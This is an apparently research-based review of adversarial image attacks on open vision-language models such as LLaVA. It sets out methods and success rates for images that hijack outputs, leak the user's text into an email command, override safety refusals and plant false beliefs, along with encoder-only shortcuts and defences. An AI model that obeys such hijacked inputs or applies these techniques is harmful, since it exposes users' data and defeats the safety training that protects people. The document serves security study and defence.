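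According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google and OpenAI now return fewer token probabilities than they used to, and Anthropic's Claude models have never returned any. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, but Google withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards. OpenAI's GPT-4o also gave up to 20, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 give at most 5, and only in some configurations. A list of 5 is little help at the start of an attack, because the target word is probably not on it.

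A company that hosts a model can also see the queries sent to it, and thousands of nearly identical images from one account look suspicious. An attacker who downloads the weights can run the same queries without anyone seeing them.

None of this makes closed models more robust. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, warn that a defence may amount to "security through obscurity" if it works only while the attacker lacks the weights. An attacker can also optimise an image on an open model and try it on a closed one, with mixed results.

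### Images are easier to optimise than text

Open weights help attackers who use text as well, but less, because they have to swap whole tokens.

Qi and colleagues compared image and text inputs on MiniGPT-4, another open vision-language model, in which an image takes up 32 positions in the prompt. They first calculated that there are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible images of 224 by 224 pixels, against 10¹²⁸ possible texts of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Images are probably easier to optimise more because an attacker can follow a gradient through the space of images in small steps than because there are more of them, since even 10¹²⁸ texts are too many to search one by one.

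The text and image attacks used the same loss, the same number of steps and the same 32 positions. The text attack took roughly 12 times as much computation but still ended with a higher loss, even when the image had to stay within 16/255 of an ordinary photograph. It was also weaker overall at overriding the model's refusals.

Qi and colleagues cautioned that no theory guarantees this result and that better methods for searching text could narrow the gap. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) gave evidence that the text methods of the time were poor. They built test cases where a brute-force search had shown that an adversarial text existed, and the best methods failed to find one. Against Vicuna, the language model in the original LLaVA, those methods succeeded at most 8% of the time, whereas adversarial images worked easily on open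 vision-language models. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues concluded that the failure of text attacks did not prove the models safe, and conjectured that stronger text attacks would follow.

Stronger text attacks followed, beginning in the same year with GCG, which uses gradients to shortlist token replacements before testing them. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) cites GCG success rates of 100% on Vicuna-7B and 88% on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, though the attack required a very large amount of computation. Bailey and colleagues ran GCG on the LLaMA-2 variant of LLaVA with the image input left empty, and it still did worse than their images, though it had only an eighth as many prompt positions.

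Methods for searching text have kept improving. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's exact gradients with quick predictions of them, and gets 2 to 2.4 times as many successful attacks in the same time. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent repeatedly designed, programmed and tested new algorithms of this type, and found some that beat the best existing methods. Both results compare one text method with another, so they do not measure how much of the gap between text and images remains. But images had a large advantage in mid-2023 partly because text methods were weak, and it is no longer safe to assume that text attacks are impractical.

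### What an attack costs

Bailey and colleagues spent at most 12 hours optimising each image meant to make the model output an exact sentence, using one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. If renting the processor costs two dollars an hour, each image costs at most $24. Training LLaVA-1.5 took about a day on eight processors, or about 16 times as much processor time. The attacker can also reuse the image, since it works across many prompts.

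Limited computing power is more of a problem for researchers, who need hundreds of images to measure a success rate. Schlarmann and Hein used 500 steps in their large tests because they didn't have the computing power for more, and they expected attackers with more of it to do better.

Most of the computing goes into the language model, and Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, found a way to leave it out. They pick a second image that shows what the model should "see", and alter the first until the vision encoder gives both nearly the same features:

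minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x*)‖² over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The attacker only has to compute gradients through the vision encoder, which held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four models tested. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, CLIP's image encoder has about 300 million parameters, a little over 2% of the total. In one example, a model described an altered photograph of a tank as an ambulance.

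Attacking only the encoder cut memory use on an 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 from 44–47% of the card's memory to 13–16%. The lower range is roughly 10 to 13 gigabytes, which fits on some graphics cards for home computers. On Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

With this shortcut, the attacker can make one picture pass for another but cannot directly choose the words of the answer. The shortcut also often fails when the attacker wants a particular result. Zini and colleagues paired photographs at random and allowed large perturbation budgets, from about 13/255 to 51/255. Granite-Vision, the most vulnerable of the four models tested, described the second photograph in at most 47% of cases, and Phi-3.5-Vision did so in about 2%. Untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on all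 four.

Even so, the method means that open weights expose more systems to attack. Zini and colleagues point out that an attacker can prepare an image on a public encoder and use it against any system that contains the same one. LLaVA's developers left CLIP's parameters unchanged, so an attacker would not need to download LLaVA. A company that keeps its language model secret but builds on an unmodified public encoder has also given attackers part of what they need.

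### What cannot be recalled, and what outsiders can repair

A company that finds a flaw in a model it runs on its own servers can replace the model for everyone at once, and can filter images or block accounts in the meantime. LLaVA's developers cannot do this for copies that other people have downloaded. They can publish a better version, but existing copies and the products built on them keep the flaw until someone updates them. An adversarial image that worked on the July 2023 files will still work on those files today if the software prepares the image and the prompt in the same way.

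The same access let outsiders find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues studied open vision-language models because the public could not yet use the image input of GPT-4 and its competitors. Using open models, they showed that images could override safety training before the larger companies had released comparable products. Other groups can repeat such experiments on the same weights, which is harder with a commercial model that may change from month to month. Fox and colleagues, who tested LLaVA-1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision side by side, list reproducibility and public scrutiny among the benefits of open weights, but also note the security concerns.

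Defenders need gradients as much as attackers do. Mądry and colleagues describe the training of a robust model as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(x + δ, y) over all allowed δ ]

The part in brackets is the untargeted attack, which the defender has to run repeatedly while adjusting the weights. This requires access to the weights, which only the company has for a closed model. LLaVA's open release allowed outside researchers to try it. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that targeted attacks on LLaVA with its original CLIP encoder succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The paper's modified versions of LLaVA suppressed these attacks and still produced good captions, even with perturbations of up to 8/255, where an earlier defence had largely failed.

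## What did the experiments on LLaVA with LLaMA-2 show?

One slightly altered image can control how LLaVA with LLaMA-2 answers a wide range of prompts. Such images made the model repeat a sentence of the attacker's choice, copy the user's text into a command, or comply with requests that it normally refuses. Making it treat a false statement as true required much larger changes to the pixels. LLaMA-2-Chat's safety training worked well with ordinary photographs but gave little protection against optimised images.

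### One image for many prompts

The central study is *Image Hijacks*, which Bailey and colleagues released in 2023 and presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. They attacked the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA that uses LLaMA-2.

Someone who plants an image on a web page doesn't know what a user will ask about it. Bailey and colleagues therefore described each behaviour as a rule B that gives a target answer B(q) for every prompt q. They used PGD to look for a single image that keeps the total loss low over many prompts.

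Most of the tests used prompts from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 everyday instructions written by an OpenAI model. The researchers tested each image on new instructions, because an image that works only on the instructions used to make it would be of little use to an attacker.

The experiments covered four behaviours. The simplest was to output a fixed sentence inviting the user to download a guide, so B(q) was the same for every prompt. The test for this behaviour used 1,000 held-out instructions and counted a success only if the answer matched the sentence exactly.

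In the context-leak test, the model had to write a correctly formatted command that would email the user's text to someone else. If the user typed "Book a table for two", the command had to contain those words. This is harder than producing a fixed sentence, because the model has to copy text that was not used in the optimisation. Bailey and colleagues had in mind a future personal assistant that would carry out such commands, but they did not build one. The test measured only whether the model wrote the command.

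The safety-override test used 100 held-out requests that the model is supposed to refuse. The researchers read the answers and counted a success if the model made a reasonable effort to comply. For the false-belief test, they wrote 20 questions whose answers depend on whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or Rome, and again judged the answers by hand.

### Results by perturbation budget

| Largest change per pixel value | Fixed sentence | Context leak | Safety override | False belief |
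|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| 64/255 | not run | not run | not run | 70% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |

The abstract of *Image Hijacks* states that all four attacks succeed more than 80% of the time and need only small changes to the image, but the results support both claims together for only three of the attacks. When each pixel value could change by at most 16/255, about 6% of its range, the fixed-sentence, context-leak and safety-override attacks each succeeded at least 90% of the time. The false-belief attack succeeded 10% of the time under that limit, and passed 80% only when the pixel changes were unrestricted.

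The first three attacks have almost no effect at 2/255 but a strong one at 4/255. A working image may still exist within 2/255, but Bailey and colleagues did not find one in the time they allowed. Schlarmann and Hein made OpenFlamingo produce chosen sentences with changes of only 1/255, but each of their images had to work for only one prompt. An image that has to work for thousands of prompts probably needs larger changes.

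Small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The context leak succeeded less often at 8/255 than at 4/255, even though the larger budget allows every image the smaller one does. Each success rate is for one image that the search happened to find, and at 8/255 the search must have missed better ones. In the safety-override test, the rate was 10% at 1/255 and 4% for the unaltered photograph, a difference of six requests that could easily be chance.

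The safety-override rate fell to 64% when there was no limit on changes to the image. Bailey and colleagues found that the optimisation had gone too far in the failed cases, where the model agreed to the request and then stopped without giving any help. A program that only searched for refusal phrases would have counted those answers as successes.

Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Seeing the Threat*, sorted LLaVA-1.5's answers to harmful requests with adversarial images into five groups. The model refused outright in 58% of cases and did not refuse at all in 19%. The remaining 23% were vague refusals, refusals that still gave some help, and answers that did not follow the request. The attack's success rate therefore ranges from 19% to 42%, depending on which of these remaining answers count as successes. Success rates from different papers are hard to compare unless the papers used the same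 criteria.

Most of the hijacks started from a photograph of the Eiffel Tower. To check whether this photograph was unusually easy to attack, Bailey and colleagues repeated a version of the context leak with five random photographs from ImageNet and a budget of 32/255. Each image had to make the model put the user's text between a different set of random dictionary words. The average success rate was 90%, close to the 96% for the Eiffel Tower photograph, even though they had tuned the method only on that one.

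### Attacks that change only part of the image

Bailey and colleagues changed pixels only inside a square patch, with no limit on how much each pixel could change, to imitate an attacker who controls only part of a screenshot.

| Patch | Share of the image | Fixed sentence | Context leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed place, 40 × 40 pixels | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed place, 60 × 60 pixels | 7% | 95% | 4% |
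| Fixed place, 80 × 80 pixels | 13% | 100% | 79% |
| Fixed place, 100 × 100 pixels | 20% | 100% | 92% |
| Random place, 120 × 120 pixels | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Random place, 160 × 160 pixels | 51% | 98% | 0% |
| Random place, 200 × 200 pixels | 80% | 99% | 36% |

A patch covering 7% of the image was enough to make LLaVA produce the fixed sentence. The patch overlaps 25 to 36 of the 256 squares into which CLIP divides the image, so the pixels behind most of the visual tokens did not change. The altered squares can still affect the tokens for the other squares through CLIP's attention layers.

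The attack became much harder when the patch could appear anywhere in the image. The patch then had to cover about half the image to produce the fixed sentence reliably, and even one covering 80% leaked the user's text only 36% of the time. A web page may look different on each visitor's screen, so the results for random positions are probably the better guide to an attack through screenshots.

The patches for random positions also looked different from the other hijacks, which resembled the original photograph or noise. They contained recognisable things, including words from the target sentence and an arrow pointing down. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the optimisation could no longer rely on details that matter only in one position, and had to use features the model interprets the same way everywhere. If so, these patches work partly like printed text.

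### Making the model answer as if a false statement were true

The false-belief attack needed a different kind of target, because there were no ready-made sample answers that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and writing thousands by hand would have taken a long time. Bailey and colleagues instead used a method they call Prompt Matching, in which the model produces the targets itself. They put a written instruction to treat the false statement as a fact before each prompt and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to every possible next token. They then optimised an image so that the model gave the same probabilities without the instruction.

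If P(v) is the probability of token v with the written instruction and p(v) its probability with the image alone, the loss at each position of the answer is

−Σ P(v) log p(v), where the sum runs over all tokens v

The model's full probabilities give the optimisation more information than its finished answers would. When asked for the capital of the United States, for example, the model answers "Washington" with or without an instruction saying that the Eiffel Tower has moved, so the answer is no help in adjusting the image. But the instruction might lower the probability of "Washington" from 0.97 to 0.95 and raise those of a few other words, and the image can be adjusted to reproduce that pattern. The researchers also added 30,000 requests to repeat the previous sentence, presumably because the answers to these depend directly on the hidden instruction.

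The best image changed the model's answers to more than one question. When asked which river runs beside the Eiffel Tower, the model named the Tiber, which flows through Rome, so the image did more than make it repeat a sentence about Rome.

Of the four attacks, this one has the least evidence. Its 85% success rate is 17 questions out of 20, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 95%. The 5% success rate at a budget of 8/255 is a single question. The written instruction succeeded on all 20 questions, so an attacker who can add text to the prompt does not need the image. The attack also worked worst at the smallest budgets, where it would have been hardest to notice. It reached 70% at a budget of 64/255, which lets each pixel value change by a quarter of its full range.

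### Images did not beat text everywhere

For comparison, Bailey and colleagues ran GCG on three of the four behaviours, with 32 tokens added to the end of every prompt.

| Behaviour | Text attack | Image attack, 4/255 | Image attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 13.5% | 94% | 99% |
| Context leak | 0% | 80% | 73% |
| Safety override | 82% | 76% | 92% |

Image attacks clearly outperformed the text attack on the first two tests, although requiring an exact match makes the text attack look weaker than it was. In the fixed-sentence test, most of the model's answers to the text attack contained the target sentence followed by some extra tokens. Turning an answer into the target would have taken about 12 single-character edits on average. The text attack did fail in the context leak test, where the model wrote fragments of the command but did not fill it in properly, and its answers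 were about 94 edits from the target on average.

In the safety-override test, the text attack did better than the image with a budget of 4/255 and the image with no limit, which reached 64%. It succeeded on ten fewer requests out of 100 than the best images. Bailey and colleagues also saw less of the empty agreement with the text attack that had spoiled some of the image attacks. Since the text attack had far fewer prompt positions than the image, these results can't show that text is the weaker channel in general. They support the narrower conclusion that images were much better at making the model produce an exact output and somewhat better at overriding its refusals.

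The text attack requires control over the end of the user's prompt. Users who want to get around a chatbot's refusals have that control, but a stranger who places a picture on a website does not. The image attack is therefore the more realistic threat, as well as the more successful one, for the fixed sentence and the context leak, in which the user is the victim.

### Did LLaMA-2-Chat's safety training protect the combined model?

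Safety training made a clear difference unless the image had been optimised. With the unaltered photograph of the Eiffel Tower, the model complied with 4 of the 100 requests in the safety-override test. With the best altered versions of the same photograph, it complied with 92. Because only the pixels changed, the alterations account for 88 of the 92 successes.

Qi and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure. They gave three vision-language models 1,225 text openings that tend to elicit toxic continuations. Perspective API, a commercial classifier, scored each continuation for six kinds of toxicity, such as threats and profanity. The figures below show the share of continuations with at least one kind, for a harmless picture and for the most effective adversarial image.

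| Model | Language model | Harmless image | Adversarial image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 9.2% | 52.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna-13B | 34.8% | 67.2% |
| InstructBLIP | Vicuna-13B | 34.2% | 61.3% |

With a harmless image, LLaVA with LLaMA-2 produced toxic text about a quarter as often as the two models built on Vicuna. With an adversarial image, it was still the least toxic of the three, but the gap had mostly closed, and its rate had risen by more percentage points than either of the others. Its rate was 30.3% with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 52.3% with 32/255, and larger perturbations did not raise it further. The effect extended beyond the kind of toxicity the researchers had optimised the image for. Profanity, for example, rose from 5.0% to 43.5% of continuations.

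The percentages depend on the classifier, but both classifiers showed a large increase. The second, Detoxify, flagged 6.4% of continuations as toxic with the harmless image and 39.7% with the altered image at 32/255.

Qi and colleagues built their own LLaMA-2 version of LLaVA instead of using the publicly available one. Unlike LLaVA's developers, they kept LLaMA-2-Chat's weights fixed to preserve its safety training. An optimised image still raised toxic output more than fivefold. Loss of safety training cannot explain this result, because the language model's weights were exactly those that Meta released. Qi and colleagues conclude that safety training on text does not protect a model's image input "for free".

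### Learning to see can weaken refusals

LLaVA complied with 4% of requests when given an unaltered photograph, although LLaMA-2-Chat is known for refusing such requests. Bailey and colleagues suspected that LLaVA's training had undone some of Meta's safety work. They cited *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which tested this effect directly on the smaller LLaMA-2-7B-Chat.

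That study connected the model to CLIP and trained it for one pass through LLaVA's instruction data. GPT-4 then rated the model's answers to harmful instructions from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from zero before the training to 18.8% afterwards.

Text-only training had nearly the same effect, so pictures are not needed to cause the damage. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after one pass through Alpaca, and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly, another collection of everyday instructions. Further training on each of these collections mostly rewards the model for doing what the user asks, which seems to weaken its tendency to refuse.

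The 18.8% is not directly comparable to the 4% from Bailey and colleagues. The models differ in size, and the two studies used different requests and judged the answers differently. The photograph given to the model in the 4% test may also have contributed to that result.

Comparisons between other vision-language models and their underlying language models gave similar results. Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, compared three such pairs and labelled 1,800 answers by hand. All three vision-language models gave harmful answers more often than their language models did. LLaVA-1.5's rate of harmful answers was 6 percentage points higher than that of its language model, Vicuna, on plain questions, and 27.5 points higher when the question followed a text designed to defeat safety training. Pantazopoulos and colleagues attribute this to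 forgetting, in which a model whose visual training includes no refusals gradually loses the ability to refuse.

The experiment cannot separate forgetting from the effect of having an image, because the vision-language models received a picture in every test. A plain white picture stood in for text alone, but even that strongly affects how LLaVA-1.5 responds.

### Even a blank image can weaken refusals

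The cleanest way to measure an image's effect is to give the same model the same request with and without one. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that a blank image raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5's compliance with harmful requests by 28 percentage points. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 100 other requests in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 37% without an image to 76% with one. Each comparison used the same weights with and without the image, so forgetting can't explain the difference. Forgetting and Vicuna's weaker safety training may each explain part of the 37%.

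Ordinary photographs have a similar effect on this model. In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) gave 750 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B and to a version of LLaVA-1.5 built on it. Vicuna gave unsafe answers to 26.1% of them. LLaVA-1.5 did so for 68.3% when each request came with a related photograph from the web, more than the 59.1% when it came with an adversarial image.

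The LLaMA-2 variant, by contrast, complied with only 4% of requests before the image was optimised. The requests and judges differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that LLaMA-2-Chat's safety training carried over to ordinary images much better than Vicuna's did. A high success rate against LLaVA-1.5 is therefore weak evidence that the altered pixels caused the compliance, unless the same study reports the rate for an unaltered image.

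### Why an image can stop a model from refusing

Wei and colleagues argue that the model still recognises a request as harmful when an image accompanies it, so a failure to recognise harm does not explain why it complies. When LLaVA-1.5 complied with harmful requests, its answers often included warnings that the action was illegal or dangerous.

The researchers also examined the model's internal vectors at the last position of the input in each layer. A simple classifier could use these vectors to distinguish harmless requests, harmful requests the model refused, and harmful requests it answered. It did so almost perfectly in the middle and later layers. If the model had mistaken the harmful requests it answered for harmless ones, the vectors for those two groups should have looked alike.

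Wei and colleagues then measured how an image moves the model from refusing to answering. Let μ_ref be the average vector for refused requests and μ_ans the average for harmful requests that the model answered. The direction from one to the other is

d = (μ_ans − μ_ref) / ‖μ_ans − μ_ref‖

If h is the vector for a request with an image and h₀ the vector for the same request without one, the part of the image's effect that lies along this direction is

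s = (h − h₀) · d

In a model with only two dimensions, d might be (1, 0) and the image might shift the vector by (3, 4). Then s is 3, and the remaining 4 carries information unrelated to refusing, such as what the picture shows. In LLaVA-1.5, s was larger for requests the model answered than for those it refused, and close to zero for harmless requests.

Some of this follows from the definition, because the researchers chose d to point towards the answered requests. Two further results are stronger evidence. A direction computed from one collection of requests also separated answers from refusals in other collections, including some with optimised images. And when the researchers subtracted the shift along d while the model was running, it refused harmful requests more often and remained about as useful on ordinary tasks. This suggests that the shift helps to cause the failure.

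Yang and colleagues trace the problem to an earlier stage, the training of the projector. In the LLaVA-1.5 version they studied, image vectors lay more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors lay from each other. Across a handful of models, a larger gap between images and text went with more unsafe answers, with a correlation of 0.71. With so few models, that correlation could be due to chance, but the researchers also tested the idea by adding a penalty for the distance between image and text vectors while training the projector. The unsafe rate with web photographs fell from 68.3% to 52.0%, still twice Vicuna's rate without images. Across all seven tests, the average fell only from 50.4% to 44.8%, against 12.4% for Vicuna alone, so the gap is at best part of the explanation.

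An image does not weaken refusals in every model. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank picture made some models refuse more often, even for harmless questions about sensitive subjects. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models with openly harmful written requests, and five of them refused more than 90% of the time whether the request came with a harmful picture, a blank one or none. The effect of a plain image therefore depends on how developers trained the model. None of these later studies examined the LLaMA-2 variant, so it remains untested whether an optimised image overrides its refusals through the same internal shift as in LLaVA-1.5.

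## Which design choices make the image input easier or harder to attack?

No method of connecting images to a language model has yet prevented attacks with optimised images. Researchers have successfully attacked models that use LLaVA's projector, modules that compress the image into a few vectors, separate attention layers for images, and image tokens from a fixed list. Some models need larger pixel changes than others, but the models differ in so many ways that nobody has shown that the connection method causes this difference. The evidence is better for the vision encoder, whose training clearly affects how easy the model is to attack.

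### Alternatives to LLaVA's projector

| Connection | Example models | What the language model receives | Does a gradient reach the pixels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projector | LLaVA | One vector per image patch, in the prompt | Yes |
| Q-Former | BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 | A small fixed number of vectors, in the prompt | Yes |
| Cross-attention | Flamingo, Llama 3.2 Vision | Image vectors, through extra layers inside the model | Yes |
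| Discrete tokens | Chameleon | Tokens from a fixed list of image codes | Not directly |

The Q-Former, which BLIP-2 introduced, contains a fixed set of trained vectors called queries. For each query, it takes a weighted average of the vision encoder's output vectors, giving more weight to those that match the query. Self-attention then mixes information between the queries. In InstructBLIP, according to *QAVA* (2025), the encoder produces 257 vectors of 1,408 numbers. The Q-Former condenses these into 32 vectors of 768 numbers, and a last step expands each to 4,096 numbers, the size of the language model's input vectors. InstructBLIP's Q-Former also receives the user's question, so it can extract different information for different questions. *Mordal* (2025) notes that a Q-Former's output stays the same size whatever the image resolution, whereas LLaVA's visual tokens increase from 256 to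 576 with larger images.

InstructBLIP therefore reduces 361,856 numbers to 24,576. An attacker can still make small changes that survive this compression, because every step of the Q-Former has a derivative, which makes it possible to compute which pixel changes will get through. The 24,576 numbers can also carry far more than the roughly 150 bits needed to choose a sentence of ten tokens from a list of 32,000. Qi and colleagues' adversarial images worked on both MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which have Q-Formers.

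Some newer systems instead shorten the image input by ranking visual tokens by estimated importance and dropping the lowest. This saves computation but gives attackers another target. *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) presents an attack designed for models that drop tokens, and finds that dropping them changes a model's robustness. It could make a model easier or harder to attack. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) cites attacks that manipulate the ranking, but also a defence that removes tokens that do not fit the rest of the image.

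Cross-attention keeps the image out of the prompt. Extra layers inside the language model let each text position draw on the image vectors. If vⱼ is the j-th image vector, such a layer computes for text position i

Cross(eᵢ) = Σⱼ βᵢⱼ U vⱼ

and adds the result to the text vector eᵢ. U is a trained matrix used only for images, and the weight βᵢⱼ depends on how well text position i matches image vector j. In Llama 3.2 Vision, the first of Meta's Llama models to accept images, one of these layers follows every fourth self-attention layer, as Fox and colleagues describe.

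With this design, Meta left the language model's own weights unchanged while training the image layers, so that step could not weaken the model's refusals of text requests, as LLaVA's training may have done. An attack through the image is still possible because the image changes the text vectors and the gradient returns to the pixels through every cross-attention layer. Qi and colleagues also kept LLaMA-2-Chat's weights fixed in their version of LLaVA, and an optimised image still overrode its training.

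### Discrete image tokens interrupt the gradient

Chameleon, another Meta model, treats images much more like text. Its tokenizer turns a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 tokens, each chosen from a list of 8,192, according to *MoMa* (2024), which builds on Chameleon's design. These tokens share a vocabulary with the text tokens, and the model can generate them as well as take them as input.

The tokenizer first runs an encoder, which produces ordinary vectors, and then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a trained list called the codebook:

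qᵢ = the k for which ‖hᵢ − eₖ‖ is smallest

Here hᵢ is the encoder's vector at position i and eₖ is the k-th codebook entry. Suppose the vectors were single numbers and the codebook contained 1, 2 and 3. Values of 2.2 and 2.3 both become 2, so a slight change in the pixels doesn't change the token, and the gradient is zero. Once the value passes 2.5, the token jumps to 3. Computing the gradient in the usual way therefore tells an attacker nothing, as with text, which is also made of discrete tokens.

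This protection has not lasted. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) points out that the encoder before the codebook is still an ordinary network, so an attacker can use its gradients to push its vectors to other codebook entries. The paper tests a model that combines LLaMA-2-7B with the UniTok image tokenizer. On unaltered photographs, the model answered 66.9% of questions correctly, averaged over three datasets. This fell to 10.0% with changes of at most 2/255 per pixel value, and to 6.4% with changes of at most 4/255.

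The rounding did not remove small changes to the image either. In a test with a different tokenizer, even the attacks that failed to change the model's answer changed about 125 of the image's 128 tokens on average. The model could evidently still give the same answer with many wrong tokens, as long as their overall meaning stayed close to the original's.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) report in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* that optimised images could also override Chameleon's safety training when the attacker had the weights. Discrete tokens may still make an attack less convenient, but an attacker with the weights can usually find a substitute for the gradient that tokenisation blocks, so they are not a reliable defence.

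### LLaVA needed the smallest changes in one early comparison

Carlini and colleagues attacked three open models in 2023, one of them in two versions, and made every model produce chosen words that it would normally avoid. They also measured how far each successful image had moved from its starting point, using the ℓ₂ distance:

‖x′ − x‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² )

Unlike the perturbation budget, this distance combines the changes to all the pixel values.

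| Model | Connection | Attack success | Mean ℓ₂ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Projector | 100% | 0.86 ± 0.17 |
| MiniGPT-4 (instruction-tuned) | Q-Former | 100% | 2.51 ± 1.45 |
| MiniGPT-4 (RLHF) | Q-Former | 100% | 2.71 ± 2.12 |
| LLaMA Adapter | Learned prompts inside the language model | 100% | 3.91 ± 0.36 |

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.86 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.6/255 per value. The distance of 3.91 for the hardest model to attack corresponds to about 2.6/255, which is still small.

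Carlini and colleagues write that LLaVA is ten times more vulnerable than the other models they tested, but the difference in their own figures is about 3 to 4.5 times. They attribute the difference to small design decisions but leave investigating the cause to future work.

The measured distances may not carry over to photographs, because each attack started from random coloured noise. They also partly reflect how the search moved, because each run stopped when it succeeded instead of continuing to look for the smallest change that would work. For MiniGPT-4, the variation between runs was nearly as large as the average. The connection was also not the only difference between the models. MiniGPT-4 uses a larger vision encoder, EVA-CLIP, and leaves Vicuna's weights unchanged, whereas LLaVA's developers trained the language model further. Any of these differences could explain why LLaVA needed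 less distortion.

### A later comparison gave the opposite order

*On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaVA-1.5 with InstructBLIP. Both used Vicuna-13B as their language model, which removes one difference between them. The researchers optimised images against each model's vision encoder alone, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, then asked the full model to name the main object.

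Under attack, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 48.3%, and InstructBLIP's fell from 89.9% to 21.1%. InstructBLIP also did worse in a test with captions. If the Q-Former made InstructBLIP harder to attack, as the 2023 distances might suggest, its accuracy should have fallen less than LLaVA-1.5's.

The vision encoders probably account for much of the gap. When the researchers tested them without a language model, CLIP's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 31.0% and EVA-CLIP's from 94.1% to 19.1%. InstructBLIP therefore started with features that were more badly damaged, and the experiment cannot show what its Q-Former did with them. The attack also differed from Carlini and colleagues' attack, which optimised through the whole model.

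A model can also look robust because it has stopped using the image. Cui and colleagues added a short description of the correct object to the question and repeated the test with larger pixel changes. InstructBLIP's accuracy rose from 68.7% with smaller changes to 89.2%, slightly higher than with unaltered images, while LLaVA-1.5's was 37.7%. Cui and colleagues suggest that InstructBLIP ignored the badly damaged image and answered from the description. They suspect this happens because a Q-Former blends text and image, but they did not test that explanation.

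### LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision

Fox and colleagues compared a projector with cross-attention in December 2025. They put 500 questions about photographs from the VQA v2 dataset to LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, and optimised each image to make the answer wrong.

| Largest change per pixel value | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
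| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| No limit | 51.4% | 31.4% |

At 16/255, LLaVA lost 10.6 percentage points and Llama 3.2 Vision lost 6.6. Fox and colleagues tentatively conclude that Llama 3.2 Vision is more robust, possibly because it uses cross-attention and was trained on more data.

Which model lost more depends on how one measures the loss. With image changes limited to 16/255, LLaVA lost 12% of its original score and Llama lost 15%, which reverses the order. With no limit on the changes, LLaVA lost the larger share.

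Llama's low starting score is a more serious problem. Meta reports 75.2% on the full collection, but Fox and colleagues measured 42.8%. They think they probably did not format the prompts or prepare the images as the model requires. A model that gets most questions wrong has fewer correct answers to lose, and those it keeps may be to easy questions that it could answer without using much detail from the picture. It is also unclear which model they tested. They call it "Llama 3.2 Vision-8B-2", but NVIDIA's *llama 3.2 11b vision instruct* page lists only versions with 11 and 90 billion parameters, and the official download is Hugging Face's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*. The "8B" may refer to the language model inside it.

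The attack was also weak, running for only 5 to 30 gradient steps depending on the budget. A thorough search should do at least as much damage with a larger budget as with a smaller one, yet Llama answered more questions correctly at 128/255 than at 8/255. Sampling error could explain part of this, since the margin of error for 500 questions is 3 to 4 points. But even when the attack could change the image without limit, LLaVA still answered more than half of the questions correctly. Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B with a longer search on questions from the same collection. The model answered 33.6% correctly at 8/255, compared with 79.0% in the test by Fox and colleagues.

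Lenient scoring probably hid some of the damage. A model's answer counted as correct if it contained any of the human answers or was contained in one. If a person had answered "no", the reply "I don't know" could count as correct because "know" contains "no".

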